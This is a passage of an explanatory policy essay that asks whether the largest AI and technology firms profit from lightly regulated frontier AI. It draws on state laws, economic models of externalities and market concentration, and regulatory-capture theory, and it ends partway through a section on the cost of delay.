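# Do large technology firms gain from lightly regulated frontier AI, and what follows for policy?

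## The firms, the rules and the question

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They write, program and analyze, and they increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since "most capable" is too vague for a statute, lawmakers usually define the category by the computing power used in training. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, so it covers more models. Only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

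A few companies build frontier AI models, and a somewhat larger number supply the chips, data centers and money. People disagree about whether the biggest of these companies gain when governments regulate lightly. The question matters because legislators rely on them for technical advice and need to adjust for the adviser's financial interest, by an amount and in a direction that depend on who is giving the advice.

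### Five groups with money at stake

"Big Tech" and "the AI industry" are too coarse for this question, because the companies involved earn their money in different ways.

Platforms are the large, diversified technology companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. All four had enormous businesses in search, advertising, software, retail or cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet) before the current AI boom, and they now put AI models into products people already use. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also rent computing power to other AI developers and resell those developers' models. Meta, which relies mainly on advertising, is the exception. A business can buy Claude through its existing cloud account, in which case the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up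 from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. A Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts the fee at about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025. The fee may be higher now, since cloud sales in the first half of 2026 came to roughly $7.8 billion and Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion on the year before, though not all of those partners are cloud companies.

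AI labs are companies whose main business is building frontier models, above all OpenAI and Anthropic. They charge businesses by the token, a small unit of text, code or images that a model reads or writes, and individuals by monthly subscription. Metered use brought in about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025. OpenAI also has a large consumer business, with more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, according to The Japan News' *OpenAI Gets $110 Billion in Funding from a Trio of Tech Powerhouses* (2026). The labs have no older business to fund them until AI becomes profitable. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $567 million. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to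 The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Chipmakers sell the processors that train and run the models. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to late October 2026, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The largest cloud companies alone paid $60.1 billion. Nvidia collects that money whichever lab is ahead. The state laws on frontier AI impose no duties on anyone for selling chips, so they affect a chipmaker only if its customers build less. Export controls affect chipmakers directly. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia's latest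 sales forecast assumes no data-center computing revenue from China, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains*.

Venture investors buy stakes in young companies and make their money when they sell, often after a stock-market listing, so a high valuation at that point matters more to them than steady profit. Anthropic had not yet posted a full year of profit when it listed in November 2026, but it ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, which richly rewarded its early backers, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Investors and labs do not always want the same rules. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm with a stake in OpenAI, is a main funder of a political group that opposed a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law, while Anthropic funded the other side, according to WUWM's *An AI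 proxy war could reshape Congress*.

Smaller developers train models below the legal thresholds or build products on another company's model. They sell subscriptions and specialized software, and many pay a lab or platform for the underlying model, which makes them customers of companies they compete with. A rule on frontier models would affect them through any duties it placed on them and through the price and availability of the models they buy.

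### Owners, suppliers and rivals at once

The five groups have financial ties to one another. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, and in February 2026 it committed up to $50 billion to Anthropic's chief rival, OpenAI. Google has put about $23 billion into Anthropic. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring left Microsoft with roughly 27% of the company, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI. It then joined AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC in a $26 billion private purchase of Anthropic shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

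Much of this money goes back to the companies it came from. Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI has committed $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud. The cloud companies also build competing models. Microsoft, which had long relied on OpenAI's models, unveiled seven of its own in 2026. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Google, Amazon and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they can see its prices and could favor their own models.

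So a rule that slowed every lab would reduce the value of the shares Amazon holds, its rental income and its resale fees. If a rule burdened only one lab, gains on another holding might offset Amazon's loss.

A firm can own part of a lab without controlling it, though. Amazon's shares in Anthropic give it no votes and no board seat, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's position on a bill is therefore a poor guide to what Amazon wants.

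### What makes regulation light

Light regulation is a bundle of features, and a law can be light in one of them and heavy in another.

The most basic feature of light regulation is that US federal law doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing an AI model, whereas a drug company needs approval before selling a drug. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invites companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

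Illinois requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours and give whistleblowers a protected channel. It was also the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The heaviest of these duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a cutoff, whether in revenue, spending or computing power, is called a coverage threshold.

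Penalties can be small enough for a firm to ignore. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that a draft US House bill proposed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which could add up to far more if a violation lasted.

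Liability rules determine who pays after harm occurs. A law can cap damages or shield developers from lawsuits, which leaves the injured to bear the loss. A law can also widen liability. A Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn would do this for AI copies of a person's voice or likeness, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

Preemption is the displacement of state laws by a national law. The national law can be a ceiling, which blocks stricter state laws, or a floor, which lets them stand. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 would have been a ceiling with almost no national duties. The House draft of June 2026 combined audits and reporting duties with a three-year ceiling on state laws about how developers build models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November Lori Trahan,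 who co-wrote the draft, turned the safety bill that grew out of it, the FRONTIER Act, into a floor. Preemption amounts to light regulation only when the national duties are weak.

Illinois's law, on this reckoning, is light on approval and penalties and a good deal heavier on duties.

The usual reason to regulate is an externality, a cost or benefit of a firm's action that falls on others and so does not enter the firm's profit. New York's law illustrates the scale of harm that worries legislators. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack without human oversight. If the developer does not have to pay for such an event, most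 of the loss does not reduce its profit.

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence makes rules serve the regulated firms at the public's expense, whether the rules are too weak or too strict. Influence alone is not capture, since a lab may back a bill that also serves the public. In Chalfant's *AI titans influencing regulation* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that governments know too little about AI to write workable rules without the industry. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, wants officials to gather information from companies but keep them from writing the rules. They disagree about how much contact between officials and companies is safe.

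### Gain compared with what?

A firm gains from light regulation if its profit is higher under light rules than it would be under another regime, so the claim means nothing without a specified alternative. At least four regimes are possible in the United States: no rules, a weak national law, differing state laws and a strict national law.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab would earn 100 with no rules, 95 under a weak national law, 90 under a strict one and 85 under differing state laws. Its managers can truthfully say that strict regulation would cost them money compared with no rules, and still lobby for a strict national law if they think the alternative is differing state laws. A smaller developer might earn 10 with no rules, 10 under a strict national law that exempts it and 7 under state laws that do not. Removing the exemption would change that ranking. A chipmaker might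 earn nearly the same under all four, as long as its customers keep building.

A firm's profit is also different from its market position, because a rule can lower every firm's profit and still leave the largest firm with a bigger share of the market.

Published estimates often leave the comparison implicit. In November 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, calculated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly by increasing tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Even if it is accurate, it concerns the removal of state laws and has little bearing on whether a national law should be weak or strict.

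### The two rival claims

Some argue that the largest firms profit from light rules because they collect the revenue from releasing powerful models quickly while other people carry much of the risk. They say the firms also use their political influence to keep it that way. Illinois governor JB Pritzker made this charge when he signed his state's AI law in July 2026, saying that many in Washington are captive to "special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

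The other camp holds that the largest firms benefit from strict rules because they can absorb the cost of tests, audits and lawyers, while small rivals may not be able to. In June 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder, in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, saw business interests as well as real safety concerns behind the call, since such reviews would favor large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese open-source models out of the US market.

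Both claims can be true at once, of different firms or against different alternatives.

### The main rules, 2024 to December 2026

- May 2024: Colorado enacts the first comprehensive US state AI law, on decisions about jobs, credit and housing rather than on frontier models.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force, with its duties phasing in over the following years.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinds President Biden's 2023 executive order, which had attached some duties to models above 10²⁶ operations.
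- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- September 2025: California enacts its frontier AI law, SB 53.
- December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, and signs its final amendments in March 2026.
- March 2026: The White House publishes a legislative framework that seeks a "minimally burdensome national standard".
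- June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary early access to new models.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, with annual audits from 2028.
- July 2026: House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, with duties for developers above 10²⁶ operations.
- July 2026: The Massachusetts Senate passes AI safeguards within an economic development bill, as Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) records.
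- November 2026: The Commerce Department issues an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips through data centers abroad.
- December 2026: Congress has still passed no frontier AI law; New York's act and the first Illinois provisions take effect on January 1, 2027.

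## How light rules can raise a dominant firm's profits

A dominant firm is a company with lasting market power in AI or in a market that AI depends on, such as cloud computing, chips, search or app distribution. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic qualify only if their lead lasts, which is far from certain.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants to curb the power of large technology companies, has made perhaps the fullest case that these companies profit from light regulation. Its report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that they "can successfully gamble on AI's future because the house always wins". They can afford years of losses on AI products that fail, they rent computers to the startups that compete with them, and they fight bills that would cost them money. The Open Markets Institute said in *Open Markets Lambasts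 House Committee's Blank Check to Silicon Valley Oligarchs* that the proposed ban on state AI laws would bring a "democracy-free decade for artificial intelligence corporate interests".

Underneath the rhetoric are four economic mechanisms, and they don't all favor the same companies.

### Harm that falls on others

Suppose a safety review would delay a model's launch and cost its developer $2 billion in profit. Without the review, the model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. With it, the chance is 1%. The review therefore cuts the expected harm from $5 billion to $1 billion. That is a saving of $4 billion for a cost of $2 billion, so the review is worth having. (Customers who have to wait for the model lose something too, which makes the true benefit somewhat smaller.)

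The developer counts only the harm it would bear itself, through lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation. That might be a fifth of the total. In that case the review saves it only $0.8 billion, so it opposes the review, and it can do so even if its managers are honest about the risk.

| Share of the harm the firm bears | Expected saving to the firm | Firm's net gain from the review |
|---|---|---|
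| 0% | $0 | –$2.0 billion |
| 20% | $0.8 billion | –$1.2 billion |
| 40% | $1.6 billion | –$0.4 billion |
| 50% | $2.0 billion | $0 |
| 75% | $3.0 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| 100% | $4.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |

The firm favors the review when its share of the harm is larger than the cost of delay divided by the expected saving, which here is $2 billion divided by $4 billion, or one half. The cost of delay therefore matters as much as the share. If every competitor also had to wait, the firm would lose fewer customers to them, and the delay might cost it only $0.5 billion. The threshold would then fall to one eighth, and a firm that bears a fifth of the harm would support the review, so a lab can sincerely ask for mandatory testing that it would not do alone. If the delay cost more than $4 billion, the firm would oppose the review even if it bore all the harm, but then the review would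 not be worth having for society either.

The $2 billion figure is plausible, since Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eleven days in the third quarter of 2026. The probabilities are invented because nobody knows the real ones, and a firm and a regulator can disagree about them in good faith.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, put the same reasoning into a model of a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and by the time people discover this, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In simplified notation, society should want a sector to switch once

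N – O > p × [ O/(r – g) + (d – 1)N/(r – h) ]

N is the sector's yearly output with the new technology, which improves at rate h, and O is its yearly output with the old technology, which improves at rate g. The chance per year that a disaster strikes and traps the sector is p, the yearly damage as a multiple of output is d, and the rate at which people discount the future is r. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the expected loss, which is the permanent loss of the old technology's output plus the damage in excess of what the new technology produces.

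A private firm uses the same inequality but replaces d with only the damage it will suffer itself. That makes the right side smaller, so the firm switches sooner than it should.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance of eventual disaster, damage runs from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The best path then takes about 43 years to reach every sector, or about 59 if the new technology improves faster. Adoption is slower in the second case because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when growth is that rapid, the loss from a short delay is small by comparison. They also work out what happens if firms bear only part of the damage. The firms' share falls from all of it in the safest sectors to a little under half in the most dangerous. Solving the equations for that case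 gives full adoption after roughly 30 years instead of 43, or 40 instead of 59 with the faster-improving technology.

The dates depend on illustrative numbers, so they are not forecasts. The result about faster improvement reverses if the potential damage is small. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse, or if early use teaches people how to use the technology safely.

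The model is more seriously limited on the question of who gains, because each sector contains a single representative firm with no rivals or market power. This firm uses AI rather than releasing it, as a lab would. The model therefore gives good reason to think that firms will want to move faster than is good for the public, but it cannot show that dominant firms will want this more than small ones. Large platforms appear only in a footnote, which gives AI disinformation on social media as an example of something that could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for the platforms.

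### Early release and lock-in

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute says in *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing* that social media shows it is "close to impossible to play catch up" once harmful business models are entrenched. One reason is political, because a product that hundreds of millions of people use every day has many defenders. The other is economic, because a company that releases early can gain users, data and business customers before rivals enter the market or regulators act.

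Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, examine whether AI will repeat the history of the digital platforms. In the 2000s, firms in many of those markets competed fiercely and lost large amounts of money for years, until only one or a few survived and earned monopoly profits. Economists call this tipping, and it resulted from economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from user data, and user inertia.

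Not all of these carry over to AI. Network effects are weak, since a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins, whereas a social network is useless without other people on it. User data helps improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra do not think it is the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can even favor firms that are behind, if each extra batch helps less than the one before. Inertia does carry over. People stick with the assistant they know, and a flat monthly subscription discourages them from paying for a second.

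A lab with a better AI model can also use it to write code and do research, and so build the next model faster, an advantage the old platforms lacked. If this effect became strong enough, the leader's lead over other labs would keep growing. But a lab gets this advantage by using its model internally, so a rule that delayed only public release would not remove it. Such a rule might even help the leader, which could keep using a model that nobody outside could buy.

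The evidence so far suggests that early release does not lock users in strongly, since OpenAI moved first and has lost about half its market share. It had about 65% of the market for access to language models in early 2023. By early 2026 it had 34%, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), while the Chinese lab DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% in 18 months. Three years may be too short a period to judge, however, since the platforms' price wars often lasted longer.

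### Distribution through products the firm already controls

Brennan and colleagues put more emphasis on what they call ecosystem power, meaning control over how software reaches people. Google can offer its Gemini model to everyone who uses its search engine. Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to office software and charge more for the package. Meta can use AI to produce and improve the ads it already sells, and Apple controls what runs on its phones. A consulting firm that already runs its systems on Google's cloud will find Gemini the easiest model to resell to its clients.

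When news of DeepSeek's cheap model spread in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Brennan and colleagues read this as a sign that cheaper models help the firms that already have the customers, though it is only one day's trading.

Cloud platforms also earn money when another company's model succeeds. According to Brennan and colleagues, in mid-2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI could sell programmers access to its models only through Microsoft's cloud. Sales through cloud companies account for almost half of Anthropic's revenue. A platform that collects a fee on each sale gains from frequent releases, whichever lab makes them.

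This mechanism has little to do with AI regulation. Google would still own its search engine even if every new model had to pass a government test. Policy Circle's *US Big Tech's AI race is becoming a race for monopoly* points out that safety rules can be excessive while competition policy is too weak, because rules about models differ from rules about who controls the market. Slow enforcement of competition rules clearly helps the incumbent. The US government sued Google over search in 2020, won in 2024 and obtained remedies in September 2025. The remedies bar Google from using some of the same exclusionary deals for Gemini, but the company had five years to build on its position.

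Distribution also makes early release less valuable, because a company that can place a model in products people already use loses little by launching a few months late. Large language models took Google by surprise, as Korinek and Vipra recount, yet by November 2024 it had the second-ranked model in a widely used comparison. A lab without a search engine or an office suite needs a head start much more, so a rule that slowed everyone equally would probably hurt the labs more than the platforms.

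Integration can also benefit customers. Korinek and Vipra note that prices can fall when one company owns the chips, the model and the application, because it doesn't have to pay a separate profit margin at each stage.

### Large investments that make delay expensive

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft together made capital investments of about $170 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 72% more than a year earlier, according to Policy Circle. Most of the cost of a data center is the same whether it is busy or idle. A company that spent $60 billion on data centers that would be obsolete in five years would lose an average of $1 billion of their value each month, whether or not it had a new model to sell. A three-month review would therefore cost it $3 billion, not counting any customers it lost.

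In practice a cloud platform would lose less than that, because it can rent out the idle machines or run older models on them. A lab that has promised to pay for capacity, used or not, as Anthropic has, is in a worse position. Nvidia is safer than either, since it has already been paid for the chips.

Some of the risk of overbuilding falls on people who never agreed to it. Brennan and colleagues report that power companies plan to spend billions of dollars on equipment for new data centers, while minimum contracts for such large customers average only two years. If the demand disappears, households may pay for the equipment through their electricity bills. This is another externality, and it encourages companies to build faster than they otherwise would.

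High fixed costs also favor large companies. A developer pays to train a model once and can then sell it to any number of people at little extra cost, so *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that industries that rely heavily on AI will become more concentrated than conventional ones. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that training a leading model costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and projects a cost of $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030. At $1.5 billion, a company with 100 million paying users has to recover $15 from each, and a company with 10 million has to recover $150. At $18 billion, the smaller company would have to recover $1,800 from each user.

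An established platform can also reserve scarce chips, spread its costs over many services and offer free cloud credits to attract developers, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out. It can pay for much of the investment from existing profits, while a startup has to rent from the platforms or raise money from investors.

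### Is the market for frontier AI concentrating?

In the first version of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Korinek and Vipra expected the market for the most advanced models to be highly concentrated, but they have since had to revise that view. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Little more than a year later, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92%. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models, roughly as economics textbooks predict when several firms sell nearly identical products.

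The two economists still see a strong tendency toward concentration in the long run. Spending on computing for frontier models has roughly tripled each year. If it keeps growing faster than revenue, the market will have room for fewer and fewer companies, but if revenue grows faster, there may be room for more. They say it is unclear which will grow faster.

Later figures show a market that is less concentrated but still dominated by a few firms. Antitrust agencies often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts the index for language models at 4,558 in early 2023 and finds that it fell by 54% over the next three years, to about 2,090. The paper calls this "moderately concentrated". That label fits the older US merger guidelines, which set the cutoff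 for a highly concentrated market at 2,500, but the 2023 guidelines lowered the cutoff to 1,800, and by that standard the market is still highly concentrated. The four largest companies' combined share fell from 95% to about 81%.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-center graphics processors in early 2024. Newcomers with enormous sums to spend have been able to enter the model market, but they have bought most of their chips from this one company. xAI is one example.

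### When rivals gain too

Light rules can raise a dominant firm's profits without helping it more than they help its rivals. Suppose they raise a large firm's yearly profit from 100 to 110 and a small rival's from 10 to 14. The large firm gains more money, but its share of their combined profit falls from 91% to 89%. Its gain is enough to make a legislator wary of its advice about safety reviews. Anyone who claims that light rules entrench the large firm must also show that they help it more than its rivals, in market position as well as profit.

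Light rules spare small developers as well as large ones the cost of tests and audits, which may take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. Small developers can also build on a powerful model as soon as a lab releases it. *AI and the Economy* mentions Medvi, a telehealth startup that was reportedly on course for about $1.8 billion in annual revenue with only two people. But not every small company feels favored. Alexandra Ebert, an executive at the data company MOSTLY AI, complains in *Our governments have sold AI out to Big Tech* (2025) that governments both regulate and deregulate for the giants. She has a commercial interest of her own, and the main grievances in her opinion piece are about public money, data and attention, not how strict the rules are.

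Small firms may also have the weakest reasons to be careful. A company worth $10 billion cannot lose more than that, so under any liability law it would bear at most a tenth of the harm in the earlier example. A company worth $2 trillion could pay for all of it. But a small company also has less revenue to lose from a delay. Which company would resist a review more strongly depends on the relative size of these two effects, so the externality alone does not show that it would be the dominant firm.

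Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more direct threat, and light rules let them spread freely. DeepSeek's R1 matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million, which *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) takes as evidence that the leading labs' product is becoming a commodity. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* projects that the cost of reproducing "good enough" performance, a step behind the frontier, will fall toward $5 million while the cost of frontier performance rises sharply. If that is right, light rules expose OpenAI and Anthropic to cheap competition that stricter rules might have held back.

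The $6 million figure may understate the full cost of developing the model, because published training costs usually cover only the final run and leave out earlier experiments. Brennan and colleagues also report a widespread belief that DeepSeek trained its model partly on the output of o1. If so, the cheap copy depended on a model that was expensive to develop. But even a copy that arrives six months late limits what a lab can charge for last year's model.

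Cloud platforms have much less to fear from free models, because somebody has to run them and many users will rent a platform's computers to do it. Brennan and colleagues argue that these companies gain whether or not computing stays scarce. If it does, they control the supply, and if models become more efficient, they can serve more customers at lower cost. This argument is a little too simple, because a platform that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers would suffer if efficiency grew faster than demand. Still, it explains why Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could publicly welcome DeepSeek's efficiency.

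Finally, an accident at one company can hurt all of them, because frightened customers and legislators may not distinguish between labs. The firm in the earlier example bears a fifth of the harm it causes and would lose $2 billion from a review. If it has four similar competitors, each with the same 5% risk, an accident at any one of them might cost it $10 billion in lost sales and hurried new restrictions. Reviewing only its own model would still save the firm $0.8 billion, which is less than the $2 billion it would lose. Reviewing everyone would also cut the risk at each competitor by four percentage points, which is worth another $1.6 billion to the firm. The total saving of $2.4 billion exceeds its loss, so the firm would support regulation even though it still pays for only a fifth of the harm it causes.

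## How strict rules can protect a dominant firm

A company may also ask for regulation because it expects the rules to hurt its competitors more than itself. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, accuses Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "regulatory capture". Sacks means that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get the rules it wants. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors.

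### Regulation as something an industry acquires

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that established firms with political power prefer rules that keep newcomers out over subsidies, because subsidies would attract newcomers who would share the money. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In trucking, people applied for more than 5,000 new licenses a year, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

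An industry can also use rules against a competing industry. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found them looser where farmers owned many trucks, where highways were good, and where railroads mostly made long hauls that trucks couldn't match. Those factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks.

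Voters put up with this because each loses too little to make a fight worthwhile, while each protected firm gains a lot. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the same reasoning to AI. He expects firms such as Google and Facebook to shape any law written specifically for their technology, and would rather rely on old, general law on injury, contracts and fraud.

Stigler's famous sentence is too strong. ProMarket lists it first among the article's five core weaknesses. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, that a rule can be good for health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. The trials that US regulators require are much easier for large drug companies to afford than for small ones, and the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many small banks to close. Stigler never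 used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying Stigler's theory to AI. His best examples are licenses that limited the number of firms, whereas the state laws on frontier AI allow in anyone who meets their requirements. He also observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. Legislators who exempt small AI developers are behaving much as he would have predicted. And even if large firms can get the rules they want, they may want weak ones, since the theory doesn't predict whether they will prefer weak rules or strict ones.

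### Bootleggers, Baptists and startups

The economist Bruce Yandle added a second group to Stigler's account. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited from the same bans because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups didn't need to conspire.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere, but argues that the developers are motivated by competitive pressure. Prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind. A company in that position might welcome a law that slows its rivals. R Street also suggests a more defensive motive, that developers expect regulation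 anyway and would rather help write it than leave it to others.

This account explains how a bad rule could pass, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is bad. The harm from Sunday drinking, for example, didn't depend on who profited from the ban. R Street's alternative is private governance through insurers and voluntary standards bodies. That would work best for harm the developer has to pay for, since an insurer has no reason to charge for losses that other people bear.

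Investors make this argument on behalf of startups. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, write that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by creating regulatory barriers that startups cannot overcome. Their firm has a stake in OpenAI, but it also invests in many young companies that would face those barriers. In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Horowitz extended the argument to open-weight models and discussed what would happen if a handful of labs came to dominate. Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His criticism carries more weight than most because he would profit from Anthropic's share of that oligopoly, though venture investors usually have stakes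 in other companies too.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Suppose a law requires every developer, whatever its size, to spend $50 million a year on testing, auditing and legal work. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm that takes in $50 billion, but half of revenue for a firm that takes in $100 million, which may well close as a result.

The large firm has still lost $50 million, so it gains only if its rival's exit brings it more than $50 million in extra profit. The rival's customers alone may not be enough. If all of them switch to the large firm, they bring in $100 million in new revenue and cost $40 million to serve, so the firm makes $60 million and comes out $10 million ahead. But if only half switch, it makes $30 million and ends up $20 million behind.

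Prices matter more, because the large firm, with $50 billion in revenue, could recover the whole $50 million by raising its prices 0.1%, provided it loses no customers. A small competitor that sells a nearly equivalent model cheaply can hold down prices across the market, so its exit could be worth far more to the large firm than the competitor's revenue. Open-weight models are so important to the argument for this reason.

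The result depends on four assumptions. First, the cost must be fixed. If the law required tests for each model, a firm with ten models would pay more than a firm with one. Second, the small firm must be unable to raise the money, but a promising startup with $100 million in revenue might easily get $50 million from investors. Third, the large firm must capture most of the benefit itself. If five large firms each pay $50 million and share the gains equally, the small firm's exit has to be worth at least $250 million to them together. Fourth, the law must apply to the small firm. The small firm here has too little revenue to face Illinois's heaviest duties, for example, so the large firm would pay $50 million and gain nothing.

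The cloud platforms and chipmakers that supply AI labs have different interests. When a small developer closes, a cloud platform and Nvidia may each lose a customer. A platform with its own model might gain more from weaker competition than it loses in cloud revenue, but Nvidia has no model business to protect. Chipmakers therefore have little reason to want rules that reduce the number of developers.

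### When the cost of waiting is larger

Some strict rules also delay launches, which can cost the incumbent heavily. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), argues that a lab recovers a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a lab recovered half the cost of a $1.5 billion training run in 13 weeks, each week of delay would cost it about $58 million.

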